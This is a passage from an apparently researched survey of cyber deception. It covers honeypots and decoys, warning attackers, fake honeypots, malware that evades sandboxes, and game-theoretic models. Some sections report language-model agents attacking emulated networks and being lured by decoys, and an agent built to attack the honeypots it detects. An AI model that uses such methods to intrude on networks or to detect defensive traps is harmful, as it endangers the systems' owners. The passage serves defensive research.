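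There is no clear sign that the warning helped participants achieve more on the real machines, which it should have done if it helped them avoid decoys. Compared with the unwarned group, warned participants made fewer EternalBlue attacks on real machines and reported slightly fewer successes, and fewer of them stole files. However, their screens showed slightly more EternalBlue success messages.

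It is less clear that the warning made participants attack less. The largest gap, 0.87 EternalBlue attacks per person compared with 2.90, comes from six participants in one group and eight in the other, because most people's attacks never registered. The significant result for this measure compares warned participants who faced decoys with those who had neither decoys nor a warning, so it cannot separate the effects of the warning and the decoys. The safest reading is that a vague warning did not make the decoys useless and brought the first alert forward by about nine minutes.

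Participants who had both decoys and a warning made the least progress on several measures, yet only 24% of them wrote end-of-day reports that dwelt mainly on failure, compared with 27% of the group that had neither. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that the warned participants blamed the deception and no longer felt responsible for failing. An evaluator who relied on their reports would underestimate how much trouble they had.

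### A warning without any decoys

Among participants whose network had no decoys, the 28 who heard the warning made about as many detected EternalBlue attacks on real machines as those who didn't. They reported fewer successful exploits, 4.8 on average compared with 8.4, and a smaller share of them stole valuable files (14% compared with 26%). None of these differences was statistically significant. Suspicion alone may have held the warned participants back, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

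Some of them were nevertheless sure they had encountered deception. One wrote that the network "was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false trails. Another said that successful deception was one reason they had not broken into anything. The questionnaire may have encouraged such answers, because it included a question for warned participants about the nature of any deception they had found.

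Among participants who were warned of deception but faced no decoys, those who believed more strongly that they were being deceived tended to be less confident, although the relationship was only marginal. Among warned participants who did face decoys, stronger belief went with higher confidence. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that finding evidence for the warning reassured people, while finding none left them less sure of their strategy.

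The researchers also think the network was too tidy for the warning to have its full effect. It had no real users and few of the mistakes, neglected settings and broken rules that build up on a working network, so participants had little to misread as deception. In the pilot, which ran on a working network, a red team mistook real machines for decoys. The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving the same warning on a tidy network and a messy one.

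### Whether to keep decoys secret

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues cite a 2006 argument by Yuill, Denning and Feer that attackers who know about deception begin to see it where there is none and to treat harmless oddities as traps. The Tularosa study appears to support this argument, because on many measures the group with both decoys and a warning differed most from the group with neither. The usual view, however, is that decoys have to stay hidden to work. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey of deception research by Fraunholz and colleagues, which reported that deception is significantly more effective when attackers don't know about it.

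The two positions conflict less if "knowing about deception" can mean different things. Participants in the Tularosa study learned only that there might be deception. This gave them a reason to be suspicious, but no way to check whether a machine was a decoy, which a product's manual would give them. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that decoys would work less well if defenders revealed the product, its settings and the parts of the network it covers.

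Even a small change in the wording of a warning may affect what attackers do. When researchers in the pilot told participants specifically to expect decoy machines, the participants started more slowly. In the Tularosa study, which used the vaguer word "deception", warned participants reached the decoys sooner.

Whether to announce decoys also depends on what the defender wants. Defenders have reason to stay quiet if they hope to keep intruders busy or watch them at work, since unwarned participants retried failed exploits more often and were twice as likely to try logging in to a decoy. If they only want an early alarm, they seem to lose nothing by announcing that decoys exist, at least against people who behave like Tularosa's participants.

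Those participants were paid to work on one particular network and could not choose another, so Tularosa could not measure whether decoys deter attackers from targeting a company at all. A criminal who reads that a company uses decoys can attack another company instead. That would be an excellent result for the first company, but it would not show up in its alerts. A state agency that wants one particular company's secrets cannot switch targets in this way.

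Reeves and Ashenden, in *It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You*, point out that attackers are becoming aware of deception technology, but little is known about how this changes their behaviour inside a victim's network. If they are right, whether a company announces its decoys may become less important, because attackers will expect them either way. Researchers would also find it harder to recruit a group to represent unsuspecting attackers.

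Field trials could provide evidence from real intruders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the first lessons from its trials in *Cyber deception trials* (December 2025). According to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and cyber deception tactics*, the agency wanted to know whether decoys make network activity easier to see, help defenders search for threats and influence how attackers behave.

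Infosecurity Magazine reports that one of the first findings was that measures of outcomes are hard to produce and need more development. This is a particular problem for the secrecy question, because a company that cannot measure what its decoys achieve cannot tell whether announcing them helped. Companies that choose to announce their decoys may also differ from the rest in size, staff or the attackers they face, so a fair trial would decide at random which ones made an announcement. Even the 121 organisations in the NCSC's trials might be too few if most had no serious intrusion at the time.

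### Questionnaires for people and language models

The questionnaire in *Honeyquest* shows participants short items on a screen. Some are harmless, some contain a real weakness, and some contain a decoy that the researchers added. In *Beyond Honeypots*, Kahlhofer gives the question as "What is your next step?" Participants answer by marking parts of the item.

Participants complete eight practice items and then see the rest in random order. The first 100 contain equal numbers of the three kinds. This mixture matters because a participant who saw only decoys would soon expect one every time.

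*Honeyquest* tested 25 kinds of decoy and 19 real weaknesses with 47 people. On average, participants were about 22% less likely to find a real weakness when decoys were present. A decoy can therefore protect something else by drawing attention away from it, even if nobody acts on the alert it triggers.

Prinos, Brush and Denton gave the questionnaire to language models in *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026). *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper based on their study, reports 10,962 decisions by 21 models from 10 providers. It reports that the models fell for deception 78.5% of the time, 2.1 times the rate for 47 human red teamers. The human rate was about 37%, according to hrbrmstr's *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026).

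All three researchers work for Horizon3.ai, a security company. Its article *Beyond the Perimeter* explains that it was also one of the suppliers in the NCSC trials. The company promotes deception as a defence, so it has a commercial interest in showing that decoys work against AI attackers. An independent team should repeat the result, though this interest is no reason to dismiss it.

The comparison with people is also uncertain, because the human figures probably come from the original 2024 Honeyquest experiment, which also had 47 participants, rather than from people tested alongside the models. The models may also have been more willing than people to choose any item. A model that marked every item as worth attacking would fall for 100% of the decoys without favouring them over real weaknesses. The 78.5% is therefore informative only when compared with how often the same models chose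 real weaknesses and harmless items.

Falling for a decoy doesn't show whether a model suspected deception, because a model may suspect a trap and choose it anyway. Making a decoy more realistic could help against a model that sometimes recognises decoys and avoids them, but would achieve little against one that voices suspicion and goes ahead regardless. Asking the same question with and without a warning can isolate the effect of suspicion, as Cordeiro and colleagues do in their adaptation of the questionnaire for AI agents.

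Choosing an item in a questionnaire also differs from attacking a live system. Nothing happens after the choice, so a model cannot see an exploit fail, run another test or revise its choice. A wrong choice also uses up no budget and triggers no alarm. In Tularosa, much of the decoys' effect came from what participants did after the first failure, which a questionnaire does not capture. A questionnaire is most realistic for a honeytoken such as a false password, because a single use raises the alarm whatever the attacker does next.

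Some evidence from live systems points the same way. About nine in ten of the commands Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose in Perry's emulated networks went to decoys. But that was one model from early 2025, and newer models may be better at noticing that their attacks on a machine keep failing, and at moving on to another.

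## When real systems are taken for decoys

An attacker who abandons a machine because it looks like a decoy may be leaving a real system. Attackers can make this mistake because many real systems look odd. A defender can also cause it on purpose by disguising a real system as a honeypot, which researchers call a fake honeypot.

When a real system happens to look like a decoy, the attacker loses a target and the owner is protected, probably without ever hearing about it. The resemblance can also mislead people who are trying to help. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) counts industrial devices that anyone on the Internet can reach, and warns that such counts are uncertain because scanning services may label some real devices as honeypots and some honeypots as real devices. The owner of a vulnerable device mislabelled as a honeypot may never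 receive a warning.

Malware can also take a real computer for a sandbox, a closed test machine on which analysts run suspicious programs to see what they do. Analysts often reset a sandbox to a fresh state, so some malware looks for traces of long use, such as browsing history and personal files. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) cites research by Miramirkhani and colleagues that used such traces to tell real computers from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy. A new laptop has few of these traces, so malware could easily mistake it for a sandbox.

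A fake honeypot, which is a real system made to look like a decoy, works only if attackers would rather go elsewhere when they see it. If they leave, the owner benefits and the attackers lose any effort they had spent on the machine, but they may attack somebody else instead.

### How often a "decoy" verdict is right

The informed models tested by Cordeiro and colleagues recognised 97% of decoys and wrongly flagged 0.7% of real hosts as decoys. The 0.7% comes from a single mistake, so a calculation using these rates is only illustrative.

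In a network of 10,000 hosts, 100 of which are decoys, this attacker flags 97 decoys and about 69 real hosts, so a "decoy" verdict is right about 58% of the time. If 5,000 of the hosts are decoys, the same attacker, with the same error rates, flags 4,850 decoys and 35 real hosts, and the verdict is right about 99% of the time.

When decoys are rare, the result depends heavily on the rate of false flags. One mistake in 142 judgements is compatible with an underlying rate of nearly 4%, which would cut the 58% figure to about 20%.

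Now suppose the defender of the first network makes a tenth of the real hosts look like decoys, and the attacker flags these as often as actual decoys. The attacker then flags about 960 disguised hosts, 62 other real hosts and the same 97 decoys, so only about 9% of the flagged hosts are decoys.

The verdict is still useful to an attacker who has a choice of targets. About one in 12 of the flagged hosts is a decoy, compared with about one in 3,000 of the others. With nearly 9,000 other hosts to attack, such an attacker loses little by avoiding the flagged ones, so disguising a real host as a decoy can protect it. An attacker who needs something on a particular flagged host has much less reason to stay away, since that host is probably real.

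### Honeypots among industrial devices

The share of decoys varies widely, even among systems of one kind. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, estimated it for industrial control systems exposed to the Internet. Their census is almost certainly the source of the one-in-five figure given earlier. They used Censys data to find addresses that completed a proper exchange in one of 17 industrial protocols, then looked for signs of a honeypot.

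A host with a known honeypot signature was classified as a honeypot with high confidence. A host in a commercial data centre, or one with more than 30 open ports (separate entry points for network services), was classified as a honeypot with medium confidence, because factory equipment is rarely set up that way. A single weaker sign gave low confidence. This method identified about 15% of 140,000 hosts as suspected honeypots in April 2024, and about 25% of 150,000 in January 2025.

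Earlier studies had put the share between 0.1% and 8%. Some of the difference comes from how thoroughly the researchers searched. A 2019 study of fuel-tank monitors, for instance, found 0.4% but searched only for GasPot. The rise during 2024 is harder to explain this way because Mladenov and colleagues used the same method on both dates.

The share also depends on the protocol. In April 2024, about 8% of hosts using Modbus, the most common protocol, were suspected honeypots, compared with 92% of those using ProConOS, which is rare. The table uses some of these estimates with the illustrative attacker described above.

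| Share of decoys | Where researchers estimated it | "Decoy" verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Industrial systems, 2016 | 12% |
| 1% | Industrial systems, 2017 | 58% |
| 8% | Modbus hosts, April 2024 | 92% |
| 15% | All 17 protocols, April 2024 | 96% |
| 25% | All 17 protocols, January 2025 | 98% |
| 92% | ProConOS hosts, April 2024 | More than 99.9% |

An attacker relying on the 2016 figure would dismiss most "decoy" verdicts as probable mistakes, but one relying on the 2025 figure should believe nearly all of them.

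These estimates may themselves include real devices wrongly flagged as honeypots. Mladenov and colleagues checked their method on 1,612 fuel-tank honeypots that they had identified by signature, and found that the network type and number of ports would have exposed 99.8% of them without the signature. This check shows a high detection rate for this kind of honeypot, but it doesn't measure how many real devices the method wrongly flags. Measuring that would require a large set of devices known to be real, and the researchers could confirm only a few. An energy company told them that a device they had classed as real was real, and a Dutch research network confirmed that security researchers had set up four suspected honeypots.

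Some real devices could fail the test. The researchers found 388 industrial devices that shared an Internet address with a mail server, apparently because one router connected both to the Internet. From outside, this looks like a single machine with an odd mixture of services. A factory with enough equipment behind one router could exceed the 30-port limit.

They also tried a published sign for recognising Conpot, an industrial honeypot, and about 1% of the devices they had classed as real matched it. Most of these were on the networks of two Turkish Internet providers, so the researchers suspect an unusual configuration. If they are right, an attacker who trusts this sign would avoid real devices whose owners have done nothing to make them look like decoys.

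### When to give up on a suspected honeypot

Attackers have good reason to avoid honeypots, which are decoy machines that record their methods and limit what they can do. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* (Rowe, Custy and Duong, 2007) proposed protecting ordinary computers by making them look like honeypots. The owner would add signs such as traces of monitoring software, delayed responses and a suspiciously small number of normal files. The paper compared this to vaccination, since it might make attacks shorter and less severe without preventing them altogether.

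The signs have to be noticeable but not too obvious. In *Fake Honeypots*, an earlier conference paper, Rowe, Duong and Custy (2006) warned that an attacker who sees too many signs will realise that somebody is manipulating them. They also expected the trick to fail if it became widespread.

The 2007 paper includes a rule for when a suspicious attacker should leave. The attacker compares finishing the present attack with starting again on another machine, and should give up if

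R > (A + B) × (1 − p(1 − v)) / (1 + pd)

Here R is the time still needed to break into the current machine, A is the time needed to examine a new machine, and B is the time needed to break into the new one. The attacker believes with probability p that the current machine is a honeypot. A honeypot is worth v times as much as a real machine, and for each minute spent on a honeypot, the attacker loses d minutes later because the defender has learned something.

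In the paper's example, examining a machine takes 1 minute and breaking in takes 30. A honeypot is worth a fifth of a real machine (v = 0.2), and d is 0.03. If the attacker thinks a machine is equally likely to be real or a honeypot, its expected value is 0.6 of a real machine's. The threshold is therefore 31 × 0.6 / 1.015, or 18.3 minutes. The paper gives 18.6, apparently because it omits the division by 1.015.

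Rowe and colleagues make a more important mistake about timing. They say it should be easy to make attackers half certain that a system is a decoy "after 60% of their attack". By then, only 12.4 of the 31 minutes remain, and under the rule the attacker should stay. To drive the attacker away, the disguise has to create that much suspicion in the first 12.7 minutes, or about 41% of the attack.

The same formula gives the threshold for other levels of suspicion:

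| Attacker's belief that the machine is a honeypot | Give up if more than this remains |
|---|---|
| 4% | 30.0 minutes |
| 10% | 28.4 minutes |
| 50% | 18.3 minutes |
| 90% | 8.5 minutes |
| 100% | 6.0 minutes |

An attacker who has spent one minute examining a machine and has 30 minutes of work ahead should leave if they see about a 4% chance or more that it is a honeypot, because starting over elsewhere takes only one more minute. Near the end of the work, even an attacker who is certain the machine is a honeypot should finish, since a honeypot still has some value in this example. Signs that a visitor sees immediately should therefore deter far more attackers than signs buried deep in the machine.

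Rowe and colleagues also calculated when an attacker benefits from testing for a honeypot before attacking. If half of all machines are honeypots and the test is perfectly accurate, their formula implies that testing is worthwhile if it takes less than about 4.7 minutes (the paper gives 4.5).

The giving-up rule assumes that the next machine is not a honeypot and that all machines are equally valuable. That may be roughly true for someone collecting many hijacked computers. But if the current machine is worth twice as much as an average one, the threshold at 50% suspicion doubles to about 37 minutes, which is longer than the whole attack, so the attacker should carry on.

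Real attackers may not calculate whether to leave. Rowe and colleagues mention honeypot logs in which attackers failed repeatedly because they were committed to one approach. They suggest treating the rule as a guide to how likely an attacker is to leave, with the likelihood rising as the case for leaving gets stronger, but they did not fit this version to data.

### The altered texts and the 46-week honeynet

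A fake honeypot can deter only people who notice that something is wrong. To test how well people notice, Rowe and colleagues showed pairs of short texts to 14 computer science students and staff. One text in each pair came from a real technical document, and a program had scrambled phrases in the other. Participants had to pick the real one, and they did the same for lists of file names.

Participants chose correctly 64.3% of the time for the 12 pairs of texts and 53.6% of the time for the four pairs of file lists, where guessing would give 50%. Only the result for texts was statistically significant. Individual scores on the texts ranged from 4 to 11 out of 12.

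Rowe and colleagues conclude that attackers could notice even subtle signs in a fake honeypot, and would probably do better than students because they are more suspicious. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the participants knew that one item in each pair was fake and could compare it with the real one. An attacker looking at a single machine has neither advantage, and may not be wondering whether the files are genuine. The participants also did little better than chance on file lists, which are closer than scrambled sentences to what an intruder would see first.

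The researchers then tried to influence real attackers. They connected a small honeynet, a network of honeypots, to the Internet without a firewall and recorded attacks over 46 weeks. The honeynet contained two simulated Windows machines, and the researchers posted their addresses on blogs to attract visitors. They gradually added signs that the machines were honeypots and made no effort to hide the monitoring tools.

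Attacks became fewer and less varied over the period. The decline was steepest in the first six weeks, while the researchers were making the honeypots more obvious, and it continued after a six-week disconnection. One would expect this pattern if the signs were scaring attackers away.

But attacks would also decline if attackers examined any new machine and then lost interest. Rowe and colleagues raise this possibility, and think that most attackers finish looking over a new machine within a few weeks. The blog posts may also have added to the early attacks. When the researchers advertised the addresses again in week 41, attacks rose, though less than at first. Attacks also seemed to increase after the network had been offline, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

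A second pair of machines, connected and advertised on the same day but without the added signs, would have helped distinguish between these explanations. The researchers had only their school's firewall for comparison. It protected a different network, recorded only some of the same kinds of attack, and correlated only mildly with the honeynet over the last 17 weeks.

The experiment also used real honeypots, not ordinary computers made to look like them. It could have shown that visible signs of a honeypot drive attackers away, but not that an ordinary working computer can display those signs convincingly. Rowe and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

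### Disguising honeypots and real machines together

A defender can also make honeypots look more like real machines and real machines look more like honeypots. Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, tested this "two-sided deception" on 48 people who had passed a short quiz on computer security. Most were computer science graduates rather than professional attackers.

Each participant had an hour to attack a simulated network of 20 honeypots and 20 real machines, using a simplified set of commands. Participants earned 100 points for stealing a file from a real machine and lost 100 for stealing one from a honeypot. They were warned that defenders might use deception, but were not told how many machines were honeypots.

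The researchers divided the participants into three groups. The first group, of 14, faced real machines and honeypots with their usual appearance, so the honeypots had old software, slow replies, few running programs and many empty or locked folders. The second group, of 13, faced honeypots disguised as real machines. The third group, of 21, faced these disguised honeypots together with real machines that looked like ordinary honeypots.

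Both disguises significantly increased the share of attempted attacks that went to honeypots. The share was highest when the real machines were disguised too, but the difference between the two disguises was not significant (p = 0.25). The groups may have been too small to reveal a modest benefit from disguising the real machines, but the experiment provides no good evidence of one.

Even the benefit of disguising the honeypots is uncertain, because the disguises changed how often an exploit succeeded. A participant whose exploit fails may try again, and every attempt adds to the count. Imagine an attacker who cannot tell the machines apart at all, picks them at random and keeps trying until each attack succeeds. The success rates alone would produce these shares:

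| Disguise | Exploits that succeed on honeypots | Exploits that succeed on real machines | Attempts aimed at honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | 29% |
| Honeypots only | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Honeypots and real machines | 40% | 80% | 67% |

The last column is a calculation, not an experimental result, and participants could abandon a machine after a failure. But it puts the three groups in the same order as the experiment did, even though it assumes nobody was deceived. The other results are consistent with this explanation, since neither the share of successful attacks that hit honeypots nor the participants' scores differed significantly between the groups.

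Aggarwal and colleagues also report that people stole more data from honeypots when the machines were disguised, and call this significant. However, the p-values for the two disguises were 0.07 and 0.10, so neither falls below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper doesn't report how often participants left a real machine because it looked like a honeypot. When asked why they had sometimes broken into a machine without taking the file, participants said they couldn't find it or had run out of time.

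More than half said they chose targets partly by using a honeypot-detection command, although the instructions described it as only 50% reliable. If that means it was right half the time, it did no better than a coin toss, since half the machines in the network were honeypots. A defender may not need a very convincing disguise against attackers who rely this much on a poor tool.

### Malware that avoids analysis

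Automated attackers are in some ways easier to deter than people, because they check for particular signs and follow a fixed rule. Malware that recognises a sandbox often stops or behaves harmlessly so that analysts learn nothing from it. Defenders can exploit this by placing the same signs on ordinary computers.

*SCARECROW deactivating evasive malware via its own evasive logic* describes a program that makes real systems look like decoys, so that evasive malware deactivates itself. In tests, the program deactivated 89.56% of evasive malware samples and also worked against variants of the ransomware WannaCry and Locky. It had little or no effect on the most common harmless programs.

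Malware authors facing this method can keep the check, but then their program stays inactive on disguised computers. If they remove it, the program runs in sandboxes, where analysts can study it and learn how to detect it.

In *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020), Herzog, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues tried a similar disguise. Their software intercepted eight Windows functions that programs use to check their surroundings, and returned answers suggesting that analysis tools were present. They ran 18 malicious programs, all of which appeared to look for such tools, on one computer with the disguise and one without.

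Fourteen of the 18 started another process in the background on the ordinary computer but stopped immediately on the disguised one, probably to hide what they do. Two others behaved the same on both computers, and the remaining two crashed on both.

The 14 successes are weaker evidence than 14 independent ones would be, because those programs shared much of their code. The other four had their own code, and the disguise changed the behaviour of none of them, though only two ran properly. The experiment may therefore show that the disguise works against one widely copied check. Herzog and colleagues say their sample is too small to support a general conclusion.

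The disguise made no significant difference to the speed of four everyday programs, including Firefox and Notepad. A program written to make many checks for signs of a decoy ran about 15% more slowly. The researchers had not yet measured other side effects, which could matter because legitimate software sometimes has good reasons to make the same checks. The defender also has to keep adding new signs as malware authors change what they look for.

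This kind of disguise can't stop malware that never checks for signs of analysis. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) found that more than 40% of the malware samples collected in 2020 used at least one technique to avoid analysis. If about 40% of all malware does this, and Scarecrow's success rate applied to all of it, the disguise would stop roughly 36% of malware. This estimate is rough because the studies used different samples and some malware may check for signs that Scarecrow doesn't imitate.

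Malware that stays inactive is still on the computer. It could start working if the owner removed the disguise, and until then it gives antivirus software less suspicious behaviour to detect. Herzog and colleagues intend their method to supplement ordinary detection by slowing infections.

### What false flags cost the defender

When attackers mistake real systems for decoys, the decoys can appear to work even though they have fooled nobody. If a company installs decoys and then sees fewer attacks on its real machines, the decoys may have drawn the attacks, or attackers may have become suspicious and left the real machines alone. Both are good for the company, but the second benefit could disappear once attackers learn to tell the decoys from the real machines.

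Alerts from the decoys only partly distinguish the two cases, since attackers may do some of each. The two Tularosa groups without decoys offer a cleaner comparison, because any extra avoidance in the warned group must come from suspicion.

Disguising a real machine as a honeypot can also make it easier to break into. In the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, exploits succeeded on 80% of attempts against disguised real machines, compared with 40% against ordinary ones, because the disguise included looking easy to break into. A defender can plant false signs without leaving real flaws open, but the machine may then be less convincing as a honeypot.

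Some attackers may not leave when they see a honeypot. Rowe and colleagues consider the possibility that some people dislike honeypots enough to attack them, and argue that this does little harm on a real honeypot, where the defender records everything. A fake honeypot is a working computer disguised as a honeypot, so the same attacker would be attacking a real system. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that earlier research generally assumes an attacker leaves after identifying a honeypot, and they built Rouxii to attack the honeypots it finds instead. Disguising a real machine as a honeypot could attract an attack from an agent like that.

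Attackers with a fixed target are harder to deter. According to *WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several layers of deception, sophisticated groups are especially unlikely to attack a system they suspect is a honeypot, which would make fake honeypots most useful against the most dangerous attackers. But a group that has to get into one particular organisation might look for another way into the same network, or spend longer checking whether the suspicious machine is real. The disguise would gain the defender some time, but the attack would continue.

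## When each side reasons about what the other expects

Disguising a real machine as a honeypot protects it only while attackers believe the disguise. An attacker who expects the trick may break in anyway, and a defender who expects that may stop using disguises. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help work out where this reasoning leads.

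### Levels of reasoning

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes the usual "level-k" model, which counts the steps in such reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0 and picks the best reply, a level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1, and so on.

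Take a network of 80 real machines and 20 decoys, where every decoy looks like one. A level-0 attacker attacks everything, and a level-0 defender disguises nothing. The higher levels follow from these:

- A level-1 attacker expects no disguises and skips every machine that looks like a decoy.
- A level-2 defender expects this and makes the real machines look like decoys.
- A level-3 attacker expects the disguises and attacks the machines that look like decoys too.
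- A level-4 defender expects an attack on everything, sees no point in the disguises and removes them.

The level-4 defender does the same as the level-0 defender, so the sequence starts again. The level-3 attacker also behaves just like the level-0 attacker. An evaluator who sees in a log that an attacker targeted decoys and real machines alike therefore cannot tell from the log whether the attacker never thought about decoys or thought about them at length.

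Zhang and Sarkar point out the same problem in a bargaining game that other researchers had used to test language models. In a simple version of the game, a level-2 player makes the same offer as a level-0 player. Zhang and Sarkar argue that a game can measure depth of reasoning only if each level leads to a different action.

The level-k model also assumes that each player thinks their opponent is exactly one level below them. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) uses alongside level-k, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. That assumption is more realistic for an attacker who thinks that a few defenders disguise real machines and most don't.

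### Anticipation and learning

Attackers and defenders can anticipate each other's next move, or they can learn by changing tactics after seeing what happened. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (Major, Souza and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest based on learning, in which attackers learn what deception to expect from a defender with fixed rules, so the defender has to keep changing the rules. Lu and colleagues divide the defender's side into rounds of planning, deploying and monitoring. If the attacker sees through a deception, the defender has to either give up on it or start a new one.

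Learning requires feedback, which attackers don't always get. An attacker who skips every machine that looks like a decoy never finds out that some were real, and could go on making this mistake indefinitely. The attacker can correct it without feedback by thinking about what a clever defender would do.

Defenders can use rumours to change what attackers expect without changing the network. Rowe and colleagues suggest spreading stories about fake honeypots even where there are none, and expect attackers who hear them to leave sooner. Attackers seem at least as likely to stay, though, because anyone who believes in fake honeypots has a reason to attack machines that look like honeypots. This would still help the defender by wasting the attacker's effort on real decoys, but after hitting enough of them the attacker would stop believing the rumour.

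### How many real machines to disguise

Suppose the attacker gains 1 from breaking into a real machine and loses 2, in wasted time and risk of exposure, from attacking a decoy. The defender disguises a share q of the 80 real machines as decoys.

By attacking every machine that looks like a decoy, the attacker then gains 80q and loses 40. This is a net gain only if q is more than 0.5, so the defender can disguise up to 40 real machines before the attacker should start attacking them. At exactly 40, the attacker's gain and loss are equal, so a careful defender would stop at 39.

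The table shows the attacker's total gain, after subtracting the cost of any decoys attacked.

| Real machines disguised | Attacker attacks everything | Attacker skips what looks like a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 |
| Half | 40 | 40 |
| All | 40 | 0 |

A defender who is sure of facing a level-1 attacker should disguise everything. Disguising half removes the need to guess the attacker's level, because the attacker gains 40 in either case. An attacker who reasons well will gain at least 40 whatever the defender disguises, since attacking everything always yields 40.

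Disguising 41 real machines instead of 39 nearly doubles the number the defender loses. With 39 disguised, the attacker skips them and breaks into the other 41. With 41 disguised, the attacker does better by attacking everything and breaks into all 80. The attacker's total gain still falls slightly, from 41 to 40, because attacks on decoys count against it.

This calculation assumes that the attacker knows q before choosing. An attacker who knows that there are 20 decoys and counts 60 machines that look like decoys can work out that 40 of them are real. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other sees the move and responds. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) notes that security models often put the defender first. One game it describes also assumes that the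 attacker knows the number of honeypots but not which machines they are.

If the attacker cannot see q, the defender will be tempted to disguise more than half. An attacker who foresees this will attack everything, so hiding the number of disguises can leave the defender with more break-ins than revealing it.

If an attacker loses c by attacking a decoy and gains v by attacking a real machine, each decoy can protect up to c/v disguised machines.

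| Decoys among 100 machines | Cost of attacking a decoy | Value of a real machine | Real machines the defender can disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 40 of 80 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 of 80 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | All 80 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 of 80 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 of 95 |

A cheap test changes the answer much more. Suppose a test that always tells a disguised machine from a decoy costs the attacker 0.25 per machine. With six real machines disguised, testing all 26 suspicious machines costs 6.5 and reveals machines worth 6, so the attacker would lose by testing. With seven, testing costs 6.75 and reveals machines worth 7. The defender can therefore disguise only 6 real machines, down from 40. The limit is 2 if the test costs 0.1, and 20 if it costs 0.5. A test costing more than two-thirds of a real machine's value makes no difference, because the attacker would start attacking without a test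 before testing became worthwhile.

### Signalling games

In the worked example, the defender could disguise only real machines. In a signalling game, the defender can disguise decoys as well. One player, the sender, knows something the receiver does not and sends a message that may be false. The receiver sees the message, revises their beliefs and acts. Here the defender is the sender, the machine's appearance is the message, and the attacker is the receiver, who decides whether to attack.

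Carroll and Grosu used this model in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (2011). They looked for equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own, and required the attacker's beliefs to follow the rules of probability. According to the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, the game has no equilibrium in which honeypots always look different from real machines, because the defender never wants to reveal which is which. In the equilibria that do exist, either everything looks the same or appearance is a partly reliable guide to which machines are real.

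The model assumes that a disguise leaves no trace and doesn't reduce the defender's payoff. A later version by Çeker and colleagues, which the survey also describes, reduces the payoff for each disguise. Under some conditions, the defender in that version disguises no machines.

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, dropped the assumption that disguises leave no trace. In their model, a detector sometimes warns the attacker that a machine's appearance is false. In their example, the message the attacker sees is the machine's level of activity, since real systems are usually busy and honeypots idle. The defender can run a program that fakes activity on a honeypot, but the attacker may notice that all the traffic comes from one automated source.

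The detector in the example raises an alarm for 90% of disguised machines and 30% of honest ones. What each side should do depends on how common honeypots are:

| Share of honeypots | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Makes all machines look alike | Attacks everything |
| 9% to 19% | Makes honeypots look busy | Attacks everything, even after an alarm |
| 19% to 67% | Disguises some machines of each kind | Relies on appearance and alarms |
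| Above 67% | Makes all machines look alike | Attacks nothing |

For instance, if 28% of machines are honeypots, the defender should disguise about 53% of the honeypots and 9% of the real systems. The attacker should believe a machine's appearance when there is no alarm, and disbelieve it 83% of the time when there is one.

A more accurate detector for the attacker can help the defender. At 10% honeypots, with the payoffs in the example, the attacker should act on an alarm only if alarms are at least six times as common on disguised machines as on honest ones. This detector's alarms are only three times as common, so the attacker ignores them and attacks everything, including every real system. With a more accurate detector, the attacker would have reason to be selective and would attack fewer machines. The defender gains because an attack on a real system does far more harm than an attacker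 avoiding a honeypot.

Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't always try to remove every tell. *Deception by Design* (2015) also found that an attacker's ability to detect deception could benefit the defender. But both sides in the 2018 model know the payoffs, the share of honeypots and the detector's error rates, and each moves only once. A defender who left a tell on this advice would be relying on attackers to weigh it as they do in the model.

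### When the two sides see different games

In a hypergame, each player plays the game they believe they are in, which may not be the real one. Suppose the attacker has never heard of fake honeypots. The attacker believes every machine that looks like a decoy is one, and so has good reason to skip them all. The defender knows this and can disguise 60 of the 80 real machines as decoys, compared with a limit of 40 against an attacker who understands the trick. Major and colleagues suggest this kind of model for automated defences that need to track an attacker's mistaken beliefs about the network. The model requires someone to specify what each side believes, and the defender's advantage lasts only until the attacker's beliefs change.

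An interactive POMDP can represent beliefs that change during the contest. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models someone who acts over many steps without seeing the true situation and revises a set of probabilities after each observation. The interactive version adds probabilities about the other side's beliefs, which can include their beliefs about one's own. A defender might see an attacker pause after a scan and conclude that the attacker probably suspects a decoy. The modeller has to specify how actions affect the network and what each side can observe, and has to end the chain of reasoning at some depth with a player who doesn't reason about others. The amount of calculation also grows very quickly with each extra level of reasoning.

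In a related game by Horák and colleagues, described in the survey by Pawlick and colleagues, an intruder moves through a network without knowing whether the defender has noticed. The defender does best by watching while the intruder feels safe, and throwing them out once the intruder suspects they have been noticed.

### Whether escalation stops

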